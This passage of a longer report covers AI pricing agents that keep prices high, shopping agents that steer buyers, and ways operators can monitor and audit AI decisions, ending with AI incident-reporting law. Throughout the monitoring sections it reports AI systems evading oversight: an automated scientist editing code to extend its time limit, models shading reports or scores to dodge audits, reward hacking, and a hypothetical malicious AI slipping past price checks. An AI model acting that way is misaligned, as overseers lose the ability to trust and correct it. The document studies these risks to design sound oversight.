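Real sellers differ from one another more than these agents did. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such differences matter, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent was one instructed to maximize profit over a long period.

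| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
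| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices, as did having four or five sellers. But prices were higher with three sellers than with two, and a difference in model size had almost no effect because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Differences between sellers protect customers less if companies rent their models from the same few suppliers and give them similar goals.

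The information an agent receives may matter even more. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher market, in which sellers offered identical products and the cheapest one got every customer. Most standard learning programs ended up charging close to cost, though some pairs took millions of rounds. Language-model agents kept prices high if they could see every past price, including their rival's, and set a new price each round. Agents that received summaries of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price.

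Further tests in a market with different products linked high prices mainly to the information the agents could see. Prices fell most when the researchers hid the rival's prices or replaced the detailed history with a summary. Whether a language model leads to high prices for customers could therefore depend on what information a company's software gives it.

### Auctions and trading

Buyers' agents can harm sellers in the same way. In a simulated auction, Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed their bids close to its full value. Agents reminded that lower bids bring higher profits often bid much less, and earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids win more auctions. The seller received less money but had no competitive auction to compare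 the price with.

Fish and colleagues also cite a study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which Q-learning programs trading in a simulated financial market kept their profits above the competitive level, at the expense of other investors. The study shows that such coordination is possible, but not how often it happens in real markets, where traders use many different systems and can enter or leave.

### Whether undercutting wins

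An agent that charges less often earns more than one that charges more when they compete directly. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent told to protect profits with one told that lower prices sell more, the second charged less and earned more. In Bichler and colleagues' market, agents that worked from summaries competed against four standard learning programs over 2,000 rounds and earned 71% to 72% of all profits, mainly by undercutting them.

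An agent that charges high prices can lose most of the profits to a rival that learns quickly. In one test, a learning program stayed just below the language-model agent's price and took 71% of the profits over 300 rounds. The agent stopped charging the high price after about 200 rounds.

These results support the view that competition can correct a pricing AI, but the correction may stop well before prices reach the competitive level. Even after being told that lower prices sell more, two of the GPT-4 agents together earned about 28% more than they would have at competitive prices. If both sellers profit this way, neither has a reason to replace its AI.

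High profits should also attract new sellers. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest this would help, since the price increase nearly disappeared with five sellers. An online shop selling phone cases may face a dozen new competitors within a month, but a petrol station may face none for years because a competitor would need land and planning permission.

### Why customers can't see the overcharge

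Customers can compare sellers' prices with each other, but not with the price that competition would have produced. If five shops sell a kettle for $46 to $48, a customer who pays $46 gets the best price on offer, but still overpays by $6 if the competitive price would have been $40.

Assad and colleagues could estimate the software's effect on petrol prices because they had data from before and after it spread, and from stations that didn't use it. Drivers, who see only today's prices, can't make the same estimate.

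A company could measure the overcharge, but it has little reason to look for a problem that makes it money. An employee who finds the overcharge may also have nothing illegal to report, because US price-fixing law generally requires an agreement between competitors. There may be no such agreement if two algorithms independently learn to avoid price wars.

### RealPage

Pricing software can also connect competitors through a shared supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes a risk of collusion in which the supplier is the "hub" and the companies that adopt its software are the "spokes".

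The US Justice Department alleged that RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, played this role for landlords. According to Mondaq's *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*, the department and eight states sued in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on rents and empty apartments, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. Renters had begun suing in 2022, after the news organization ProPublica reported on the software.

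Estimates of the harm vary widely. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that rent-setting software cost tenants an average of $70 a month in the apartments where landlords used it, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. In a 2024 working paper, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated a rent increase of about $25 a month. Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been without coordination.

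The courts haven't decided whether the allegations are true. A judge in North Carolina approved a settlement between RealPage and the Justice Department in May 2026. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that RealPage agreed to stop using landlords' confidential information to help competitors set rents, but didn't have to admit wrongdoing. North Carolina's own case continued. In July, Willow Bridge, a property manager, became the fifth defendant to agree to settle with the Justice Department, also without admitting wrongdoing.

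The renters' cases have gone further towards compensation. In October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The companies deny wrongdoing. The settlements don't cover RealPage, so the renters' case against it continued. Beck (2026) reports in *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* that the judge would consider objections from state attorneys general to a possible further settlement.

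The landlords' settlements cover people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025, according to FOX 4's *Texas renters*. If 5 million renters shared the money equally, each would get about $72 before legal fees. That is roughly one month's overcharge by the White House estimate.

### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in 2023 that Amazon used an algorithm called Project Nessie to identify products on which rival shops would match its price increases. Amazon allegedly raised those prices and kept them high after the rivals followed. The rivals wouldn't have needed to share data with Amazon or even know that the algorithm existed.

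Bichler and colleagues' experiments show how easily this could work against a simple pricing rule. One such rule raised its price by a step after every sale and lowered it after a round without a sale. A language-model agent began matching the rule's price in the third round, so both kept selling and the rule kept raising its price. They reached the highest allowed price in round 21.

The FTC, which is suing Amazon, estimates that Project Nessie brought the company more than $1 billion in extra profit. No court has accepted that figure. Amazon says the project was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that it abandoned the project because it didn't work as intended. In September 2024 a federal judge allowed the FTC's claim to go ahead without deciding whether it was true. The court later scheduled the trial for February 2027.

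Both cases became public because people got information that customers don't have. ProPublica's reporters investigated how the rent software worked, and the FTC obtained Amazon's internal documents. Tenants and shoppers could not have learned this by comparing prices.

### What pricing algorithms do well

Pricing algorithms can also benefit customers. A bakery might have 100 loaves left two hours before closing, priced at $4 each. If its software cuts the price to $1.50 and 70 loaves sell, the bakery earns $105, customers get cheap bread and less food goes to waste. Software can also pass on a fall in costs within minutes, and it lets small shops adjust thousands of prices without hiring more staff.

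Even the rent software may have had such benefits. Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords who used it raised rents more when demand was strong but lowered them more when demand was weak, which kept more apartments occupied. Banning all pricing software could therefore leave some tenants worse off.

Higher profits don't prove harm either. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing. Those companies may have weakened competition, but they may also have cut their costs or predicted demand better.

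### Shopping agents that steer buyers

An AI that shops for the customer could make sellers compete harder, but it may also have an incentive to recommend the wrong product. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned that agents could steer people towards outcomes that benefit the agents' developers. According to Futurism, the regulator was concerned that an agent could present a sponsored product as a bargain. It had also found that algorithms can manipulate customers without the company explicitly deciding to do so. An agent rewarded for completed sales might learn to manipulate customers by itself.

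Amazon's shopping agent illustrates the conflict of interest. In 2025 the company introduced "Buy for Me", which can buy products from other shops, and in May 2026 it made this part of "Alexa for Shopping". *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), points out that Amazon gains if customers stay in its app or choose its advertisers' products. Customers don't know how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. The brief gives no evidence that the agent steers customers to worse choices.

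Competition between agents might not solve the problem. Suppose an honest shopping agent costs $5 a month, while another is free but steers its users into spending an unnecessary $8 a month. The free agent costs its users $3 a month more, but the honest agent's fee is easier to see than the free agent's bad choices. The free agent could easily win more customers, and its maker could use the commissions to advertise it.

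Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosing commissions isn't enough, because customers may never see the options an agent rejected. They propose a legal duty of loyalty for companies that develop or run agents, at first in sectors such as healthcare and finance. A company would have to put the customer's interests first within the delegated task, and couldn't steer them towards its own products in ways that materially harmed them.

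For example, a travel agent could breach this duty by booking a more expensive affiliated hotel. The customer might lose only $20 and would be unlikely to notice or sue, so the brief doesn't rely on private lawsuits alone to enforce the duty. To detect the breach, someone with access to the agent's records would have to compare the hotel it booked with those it rejected.

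## How the operator of an AI could monitor it

The company that runs an AI has records of every order, the options the AI rejected and the results across all accounts. It can look for faults in several ways, but each misses some kinds of damage.

### Holdouts

A holdout is a randomly chosen share of cases that the operator handles without the AI, for comparison. An online shop, for example, might let an AI choose offers for most customers and use its old rules for the rest. Because customers are assigned at random, a lasting difference in average spending between the groups is probably due to the AI.

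To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the shop needs about

customers in each group = 16 × (variation / effect)²

Suppose customers spend $200 a year on average, and their spending varies by 100% of that, so the standard deviation is also $200. An effect of 0.5% is $1, and the shop needs 16 × 200², or 640,000 customers in each group. A platform with 10 million customers can manage that. A shop with 20,000 customers in each group could detect only effects of about 2.8% or more. (The 16 is 2 × 2.8², rounded up. Both groups add noise, hence the 2, and an expected t-value of 2.8 gives the 80% chance.)

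The groups can differ in size. If the AI serves the platform's other 9.7 million customers, a holdout of about 331,000 is just as precise, because the larger group adds almost no noise. Adjusting for what each customer spent the year before roughly halves the number of customers needed if spending in the two years has a correlation of 0.7.

The main cost of a holdout is whatever the held-out customers would have gained or spent with the AI. If the AI raises profit by $3 per customer a year, a holdout of 331,000 customers costs about $1 million a year. The better the AI works, the more expensive the holdout looks, so a company may be tempted to end it after a successful launch. The company would then have nothing to compare later versions with.

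A holdout is good at finding small, steady effects that appear soon after a decision, including those of faults present since launch. It misses losses that appear after the test ends and harm that affects both groups, such as when rival shops match the AI's higher prices. Higher spending could mean that customers liked the offers or that they paid too much, so the shop should compare the price of the same basket of goods as well as the total bill.

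### Reference systems

A small company can't run a large holdout, but it can have a reference system make the same decisions. This might be a set of simple rules or an AI from another supplier. The reference system's decisions are recorded but not carried out, and employees review the cases where they differ from the monitored AI's.

When the AI and the reference system choose different suppliers, the company can compare the prices immediately, but it can't see whether the supplier it didn't use would have delivered on time. It can find out by following the reference system in a random 5% of disagreements. With 1,000 disagreements a month, 50 orders a month would go to the reference system's choice, and after a year of deliveries the company could see which system's choices worked out better.

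The company can also rerun old decisions with one detail changed. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends this for investigating AI agents that may be colluding, but the method would also help find favoritism. If an AI picks a supplier at $102 over one at $100, and picks the cheaper one when the company swaps only the names, the name influenced the choice. This test takes little more than computing time.

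An AI tested on old data may already know what happened. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) warns that an agent with internet access could download the data that researchers set aside to test it. The test cases should also resemble the company's own work. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that a single benchmark score isn't enough and that AI providers should report results for each type of task. If 70% of a company's orders are for machine parts and the rest are for stationery, an AI that handles 80% of the parts orders and 99% of the stationery orders correctly is right about 86% of the time.

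A reference system can't reveal errors that it shares with the AI, such as those caused by a faulty price list that both use.

### Random audits of finished work

In an audit, people check a sample of decisions the AI has already made. If one decision in 1,000 is faulty, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty decision (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Checking that many at $20 each costs $60,000.

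Finding common faults takes far fewer checks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether researchers still understand the work their AI systems produce. It calculates that if a failure affects a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of encountering it at least once.

Audits are less reassuring when a person checks only part of a long piece of work. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a document with 40 claims, 2 of them false. A checker who has time for only 5 claims has about a 76% chance of missing both false ones. Polished work can contain many errors. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* reports that David Yanagizawa-Drott and Olaf Willner used an AI verifier to check 1,000 economics papers written by AI agents. The verifier found errors in every paper and severe ones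 in 842.

A checker also has to recognize the fault. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, warns that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people who had come to rely on an AI became worse at noticing even its obvious errors.

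An operator can measure how many faults its checkers miss by hiding known faults among the cases it sends them. If they catch 70 of 100 planted faults, they need to check about 4,300 decisions to have a 95% chance of catching a real one, instead of the 3,000 they would need if they caught every fault they saw. The estimate holds only if the real faults are about as hard to spot as the planted ones.

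### Why audits should follow the money

Suppose an AI makes 100,000 purchases a year worth $1 billion. A thousand of them are contracts worth $800,000 each, and the other 99,000 are small orders worth $200 million in total. A simple random sample of 3,000 purchases would include about 30 of the contracts. If the AI overpaid on 20 of the 1,000 contracts, the sample would have a better than even chance of missing all 20.

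For this, financial auditors use monetary unit sampling, which selects dollars instead of purchases. The operator lists all the purchases in random order, picks a random starting point, then selects every 333,333rd dollar and checks the purchase that contains it. Each of the 1,000 contracts is worth more than $333,333, so the operator is certain to check every one. About 600 of the 3,000 selections fall on small orders. Most contracts are selected more than once, so the operator has only about 1,600 purchases to check, roughly half as many as before.

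The method is also hard to evade by splitting purchases. If the operator checked only purchases above $100,000, an AI could hide a $1 million purchase by dividing it into 20 orders of $50,000. Monetary unit sampling would still select three of those million dollars on average.

The amount at stake in a contract can be much larger than its price. The AI that sells disaster insurance collects $10 million a year in premiums but might have to pay out $400 million, so its auditors should weight each contract by its potential payout.

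### Choosing the sample

An AI shouldn't choose which of its own decisions people check. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) asked AI agents to send a random 1% or so of customer requests for human review. When the requests had no identifying numbers, four models sent none of 384. When they had numbers, the models followed predictable rules, such as choosing requests whose number was divisible by 100. A customer who knew the rule and could choose the number could avoid review. An ordinary random number generator outside the agent solves this.

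Letting the AI's reports determine where auditors look is also risky. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) calculated how an agent that only maximized its score would report the reasons for its answers. When auditors mostly checked the reasons to which the reports gave the most weight, the agent left out about 37% of its reasons. When a tenth of the auditing ignored the reports, about 98% of its reporting was truthful. Actual language models adapted their reports to the auditing much less, unless the researchers showed them how the scoring worked.

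Some audits aim to correct wrong decisions as well as discover faults, which takes much more work. An operator who knows nothing about an AI's accuracy and wants a guarantee that at most 5% of final decisions are wrong would have to check a random 95% of them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) develops a method that uses confidence scores to check fewer decisions while keeping the error rate below the chosen limit. This could save a lot of work when the errors are honest mistakes, but an operator who suspects malice would still want to randomly check some of the decisions that look safest.

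An operator who uses audits to train an AI may get better results from frequent audits than from heavy fines. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) held the expected fine constant and found that frequent audits with small fines improved a model's answers more than rare audits with large ones. Each tenfold increase in the chance of an audit raised the model's win rate in judged comparisons by about 4 percentage points. Random audits were about as efficient as audits aimed at suspicious answers.

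### Returning to old decisions

Audits of finished work can miss decisions that look sensible but turn out badly, so the operator also needs delayed checks. The operator records what the AI predicted when it made each decision, then compares the prediction with the result on a date set in advance. If a lender's AI predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default within five years and 3% did, its predictions were too optimistic or the economy was worse than expected. Comparing these borrowers with others approved by another method in the same year helps to separate the two explanations.

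The reviews cost little, but they come so late that the operator may have replaced the AI several times by then. They therefore work best when the operator keeps the old version and runs it on current cases. If the new version makes the same decisions as the old one, it probably has the same fault.

An ordinary delayed check also misses good options that the AI turned down. To find them, a lender could approve a small random share of the applicants its AI rejected. Suppose it lends $2,000 each to 500 of them and loses $1,500 on each default. If 20% default, it loses $150,000 before interest. If only 4% default, it loses $30,000 and learns that its AI has been turning away good customers. This method would be far too expensive for mortgages or start-up investments, where a single approval can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

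### Stress tests and limits

The operator can look for rare losses by stress-testing the AI's current commitments. Suppose a purchasing AI saves a manufacturer $4 million a year by buying from suppliers that all ship through one port. If the port closed for a month and the factory lost $3 million a day, the loss would be $90 million. The savings are worth the risk only if the chance of a closure is below about 4.4% a year. The manufacturer could calculate this from its contracts in a few days, but the test would miss any danger that nobody had thought to include.

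An operator can also run a copy of the AI through a simulated crisis and see what it does. This is less reliable than adding up its commitments, because the AI may recognize the test or behave differently in a real crisis.

Where none of these methods works, the operator can limit how much the AI controls. Suppose a company could survive a $5 million loss, and its AI signs ten-year contracts that nobody can judge until they end. If each contract could lose at most half its value, the company should let the AI sign no more than $10 million of them in total. The company will lose some profit to this limit if the AI turns out to choose contracts well.

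The AI must not be able to change its own limits. Passi and Singh note that when researchers at Sakana AI gave an automated scientist a time limit for its experiments, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a control system that fixes an agent's budget and permissions before each task.

### The loss that every threshold permits

A company usually investigates a shortfall only when it exceeds some threshold, since small differences are often noise. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of goods a year and reviews only months in which its AI pays more than 1% above a reference price. If the AI pays 0.9% above that price every month, the overpayments cost the company $9 million a year and never trigger a review.

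Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms. If the monthly figure typically varies by half a percentage point, a sound system will exceed a 1% threshold about once in four years and a 0.5% threshold about twice a year. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) points out that when there are too few people to review what an AI flags, the false-alarm rate matters as much as how many violations the AI detects. The paper models regulators, but a company with three auditors faces the same problem.

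The company can detect smaller losses by adding a second threshold for the yearly average. Random variation in that average is about 0.14 points, so a threshold of 0.3% would give a false alarm about once in 50 years. This threshold would reduce the permitted loss from just under $10 million a year to just under $3 million. The cumulative-sum test works on the same principle, but its allowance also permits a small loss.

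If a company monitors each department separately, losses too small to trigger an alarm in any one department can add up to a large loss. If 40 departments each ignore shortfalls below $100,000 a year, the company could lose almost $4 million a year without an alarm. The company should therefore also monitor the total shortfall across departments.

Random variation will sometimes push an accidental fault over the threshold, but a malicious AI that can see the measurements could keep them just below it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* found a slight version of this in training. When the researchers audited only answers with a suspicion score above a set level, about 3.7% more scores than expected fell just below that level. The model didn't escape audits on a large scale. An operator can make this evasion harder by preventing the AI from accessing the measurements and by reviewing a few randomly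 chosen months in which nothing looks wrong.

### Records the AI can't alter

All of these methods depend on accurate records. In a 2026 model by the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden, random audits deter misconduct only if the evidence survives an agent's attempts to hide it, according to Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes four levels of protection for records of an AI's actions. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change a record without leaving a trace. At the second, the system can only add entries, not delete or reorder them. At the third, each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. At the highest, a digital signature lets an outsider confirm the record without trusting the system that produced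 it. In the paper's tests, checking each action before it happened and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. That delay would hardly matter for a purchase or a mortgage, but it would be too slow for the fastest forms of trading.

The record also needs to include the information required to check whether the AI followed the rules. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for purchases above $50,000. If the log includes the purchase but has no field for the approval, nobody can tell from it whether the AI broke the rule. Nian and colleagues note that existing tools often leave out failed attempts, retries and approvals. An auditor might see that an AI bought from one supplier but not that a control had blocked its first attempt to buy from another.

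Even a perfectly protected record may be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a monitoring service that read thousands of public web addresses. For 74 of them, it stopped reading at exactly its size limit, so the records were accurate but may have covered only part of the page. They recommend that each record state whether the reading finished, which cases it covers and what it leaves out.

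Work is harder to reconstruct when several agents share it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that there may be no single log with all the reasoning behind a decision. If one agent finds suppliers, another negotiates and a third pays, the company needs the same order number in all three logs to trace a bad price to its source.

### AI checkers that share the AI's mistakes

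Human checkers are expensive, and Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of checking AI work will limit how much of it people can safely use. Having another AI check the work is cheaper but helps much less if both AIs make the same mistakes.

Suppose a purchasing AI misses 20% of faulty invoices and its AI checker also misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of faulty invoices get past both. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. If the two always miss the same invoices, 20% get through, because the checker catches nothing that the purchasing AI missed.

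Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

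Measurements published in 2026 also found that different models tend to make similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%, but the vote didn't show which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

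A formula in Ghanem and Al-Bander's paper converts such correlations into a number of independent opinions:

independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people. The paper also cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges. Adding more checkers of the same kind soon stops helping. If a shared weakness makes them all miss the same 10% of faults, even a hundred of them will not catch those faults.

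Results from exam and forecasting questions may not carry over to invoices, or to models newer than GPT-4o. But if more accurate models share more errors, newer models may not be more independent. An operator can measure the overlap in errors by giving the AI and its checker old cases with known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure, which is how often both models give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong. If one or both systems were wrong on 200 old invoices, and they gave the same wrong answer on 120 of them, the overlap would be 60%.

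Choosing a good AI checker can itself require many verified answers. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) studied how many are needed to be sure that a review procedure is close to the best one available. In their worst cases, a single verified answer would be enough, but an operator who doesn't know which answer that is must verify at least (n + 1)/2 of the n unresolved cases on average, which is 50 when n is 99.

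A checker that works differently from the AI is more independent of it than another language model would be. A simple program can compare an invoice with the delivery record, and a person can telephone the supplier. AI can still make human checking cheaper. Hindustan Times describes an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda in which AI reduced the cost of checking a suspected flaw in theoretical economics papers but didn't reliably replace the human judgment needed to locate it.

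Ghanem and Al-Bander also consider who controls the checker and who could have altered the evidence. They grade each kind of independence from 0 to 3, and the lowest of these becomes the audit's overall grade. Using an outside auditor therefore doesn't raise the grade if the audit relies on logs the AI could have rewritten. Using assumed values for shared errors and staff reporting, they calculate that a conventional internal audit would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure illustrates their model and doesn't come from a real audit.

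Who pays the auditors also matters. In the opinion piece *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl recalls that before 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could go to a competitor if an agency refused the top rating. A company has a similar problem if the manager whose bonus depends on how much an AI saves also chooses and pays the AI's auditors.

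### Measures that become targets

Christiano's warning about easy-to-measure goals also applies to monitoring, because an AI may learn to pass a check without doing better work. In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser et al. (2026) trace the general problem to a 1975 observation by the economist Charles Goodhart. They argue that overseers should be able to detect when their instruments become less accurate.

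Wang and Huang (2026) prove in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that an optimized AI agent puts too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation leaves out. The proof relies on five assumptions, including limited resources and an evaluation that covers only some aspects of quality. If a company rewards its purchasing AI for discounts from the list price, for example, the AI may favor suppliers that set high list prices and then offer large discounts. It might report an average discount of 30% while the company pays more than before.

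The company can keep some measures out of the AI's reward and training. If the average discount rises from 20% to 30% while independent auditors find that the company pays 2% more for the same goods, the discount is no longer a useful measure. The company should replace it but keep the audit results out of the AI's reward and training. If it starts rewarding the AI for those results too, it will need another measure to check them.

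A check can also stop working when the operator changes models. Anto and Vazquez tested several ways of supervising AI agents that set prices in *Oversight is Not Compliance*. Blocking prices that broke the rules brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, while asking for one revision worked better on DeepSeek-Chat V3. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high under every method. An operator therefore needs to retest its controls whenever it switches models.

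### A monitoring plan for the $10 billion fund

The fund's AI loses half a percentage point a year, or $50 million, without its owner knowing. Suppose the AI makes 100,000 trades a year, worth a total of $20 billion. The following monitoring plan would cost $2.4 million a year at illustrative prices.

| Check | Cost a year | What it would find | Typical time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records of every order and price quote, stored outside the AI's reach | $200,000 | Nothing alone, but the other checks need them | Not applicable |
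| Automatic comparison of every trade with independent market prices | $400,000 | Bad prices from a favored dealer | Days |
| Reference system that manages an imaginary copy of the fund | $1 million | Excessive trading costs | One quarter |
| The same reference system, compared on returns | Included above | Poor choice of shares | 4.5 years |
| Human audit of 250 trades a month, weighted by money | $300,000 | A recognizable fault affecting 0.1% of the money traded | 6 months |
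| Stress test of everything the fund owns or owes | $300,000 | Contracts that would lose heavily in a crash | Up to a month |
| Review of the AI's forecasts after one and three years | $200,000 | Overconfident forecasts | 1 to 3 years |

The audit time assumes that checkers recognize 70% of the faults they come across. The 4.5-year figure is for the cumulative-sum test with a close reference system and one false alarm every 40 years.

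How quickly the plan works depends on how the AI loses the money. If it buys from a dealer that its maker owns, the $50 million overcharge is 0.25% of the money traded. Suppose the price of a single trade typically differs from the independent price by 1% for innocent reasons. Averaged over a day's 400 trades, these innocent differences shrink to 0.05%, a fifth of the overcharge. The owner could find the fault within a week, after losing about $1 million. This assumes that the innocent differences are independent from trade to trade, and the check would take longer if they weren't.

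If the AI trades too often, its prices will look fine, but the fund's records will show that it spends half a percentage point more on trading than the reference system. The owner would see this after a quarter, when the clients had lost about $12.5 million. The higher spending wouldn't prove a fault, because the extra trades might earn more than they cost. The owner could ask the AI to trade less unless it can show that they do.

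If the AI simply chooses slightly worse shares, only the comparison of returns is likely to reveal it. The clients would lose about $220 million before the comparison raised an alarm. The owner could halve the yearly loss by letting the AI manage only half the fund, but the clients would also miss half of any gain if the AI were better than the reference system.

The plan does not include a holdout, in which some clients would have a different manager. All the clients own the same portfolio, so a holdout would provide little more information than the imaginary copy does. If the AI earned half a percentage point more a year than the reference system, a $1 billion holdout would cost the clients in it $5 million a year.

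A malicious AI would find it much harder to steal through bad prices. Suppose it took only $2 million a year and the owner compared average prices each month, with one false alarm about every 60 years. The theft would last about four and a half years on average before being caught and would cost $9 million. But an AI that knew about the price check could steal while making every trade at the market price. It might buy shares that its maker wanted to sell, and the loss would then appear only in the slow comparison of returns.

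The plan costs 0.024% of the fund, or $24 a year for a client with $100,000, while the fault costs that client $500 a year. But an owner can't know beforehand that the fault exists. Considering only faults of this size, the plan is worth its price if the chance that the AI has one is above about 5%, since 5% of $50 million is $2.5 million a year. The chance would have to be higher for a fault that takes years to find.

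## What regulators monitor and what counts as a reportable incident

The owner of a $10 billion fund can check every trade the fund's AI makes but can't see what the AIs at other funds are doing. Suppose 50 funds of that size each have an AI that would sell $500 million of shares after a sharp fall in prices. Each owner could run a stress test and reasonably conclude that the market would absorb its sale. Together the funds would sell $25 billion, and only someone with data from all 50 could know this in advance.

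An operator also has little reason to measure the costs its AI shifts onto others. If a retailer's purchasing AI learns to pay small suppliers 60 days late, the retailer's cash position improves, while the suppliers' extra borrowing appears in thousands of other companies' accounts. Regulators could in principle combine this data, but the new laws on reporting AI incidents mostly cover other kinds of harm.

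### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

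The duty probably wouldn't apply to the fund's AI because it isn't high-risk. According to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the high-risk uses include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Managing a fund and setting shop prices aren't on the list.

Even if the fund's AI were on the list, its losses would have to count as serious harm to property. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats damage as serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and adds that the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A client who put $100,000 into the fund would take about seven years to fall $5,000 behind. By then the investment would have grown to about $155,000, so it would be odd to call it damaged. The Commission also lists effects on livelihoods and the scale of the harm as considerations, so a regulator could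 argue that losing $50 million a year is serious, but a provider could just as easily decide not to report it.

A faulty credit-scoring AI is more likely to cause a reportable incident, but only if it harms people in particular ways. The Commission's examples include a system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods. An AI that overcharged every borrower by 0.2 percentage points might cost more people more money, but it wouldn't discriminate against anyone. A significant drop in accuracy counts as a malfunction, but the provider has to report it only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

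The Act also covers "widespread infringements", which are breaches of EU law that harm people's collective interests in several countries. An illegal overcharge across the EU might qualify. Under the Commission's draft, however, a widespread infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident.

Providers usually have 15 days to report an incident, counted from when they become aware of it, so the deadline does not apply to faults they never discover.

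None of this applies yet. The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The bank still describes the Commission's guidance as a draft.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI told the office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They consider that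 attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Unlike Hugging Face, which knew it had been attacked, the fund's clients don't know that they have lost anything, and the developer of the fund's model may know even less about what happened.

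### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A fund that uses such a model doesn't have to report anything under it.

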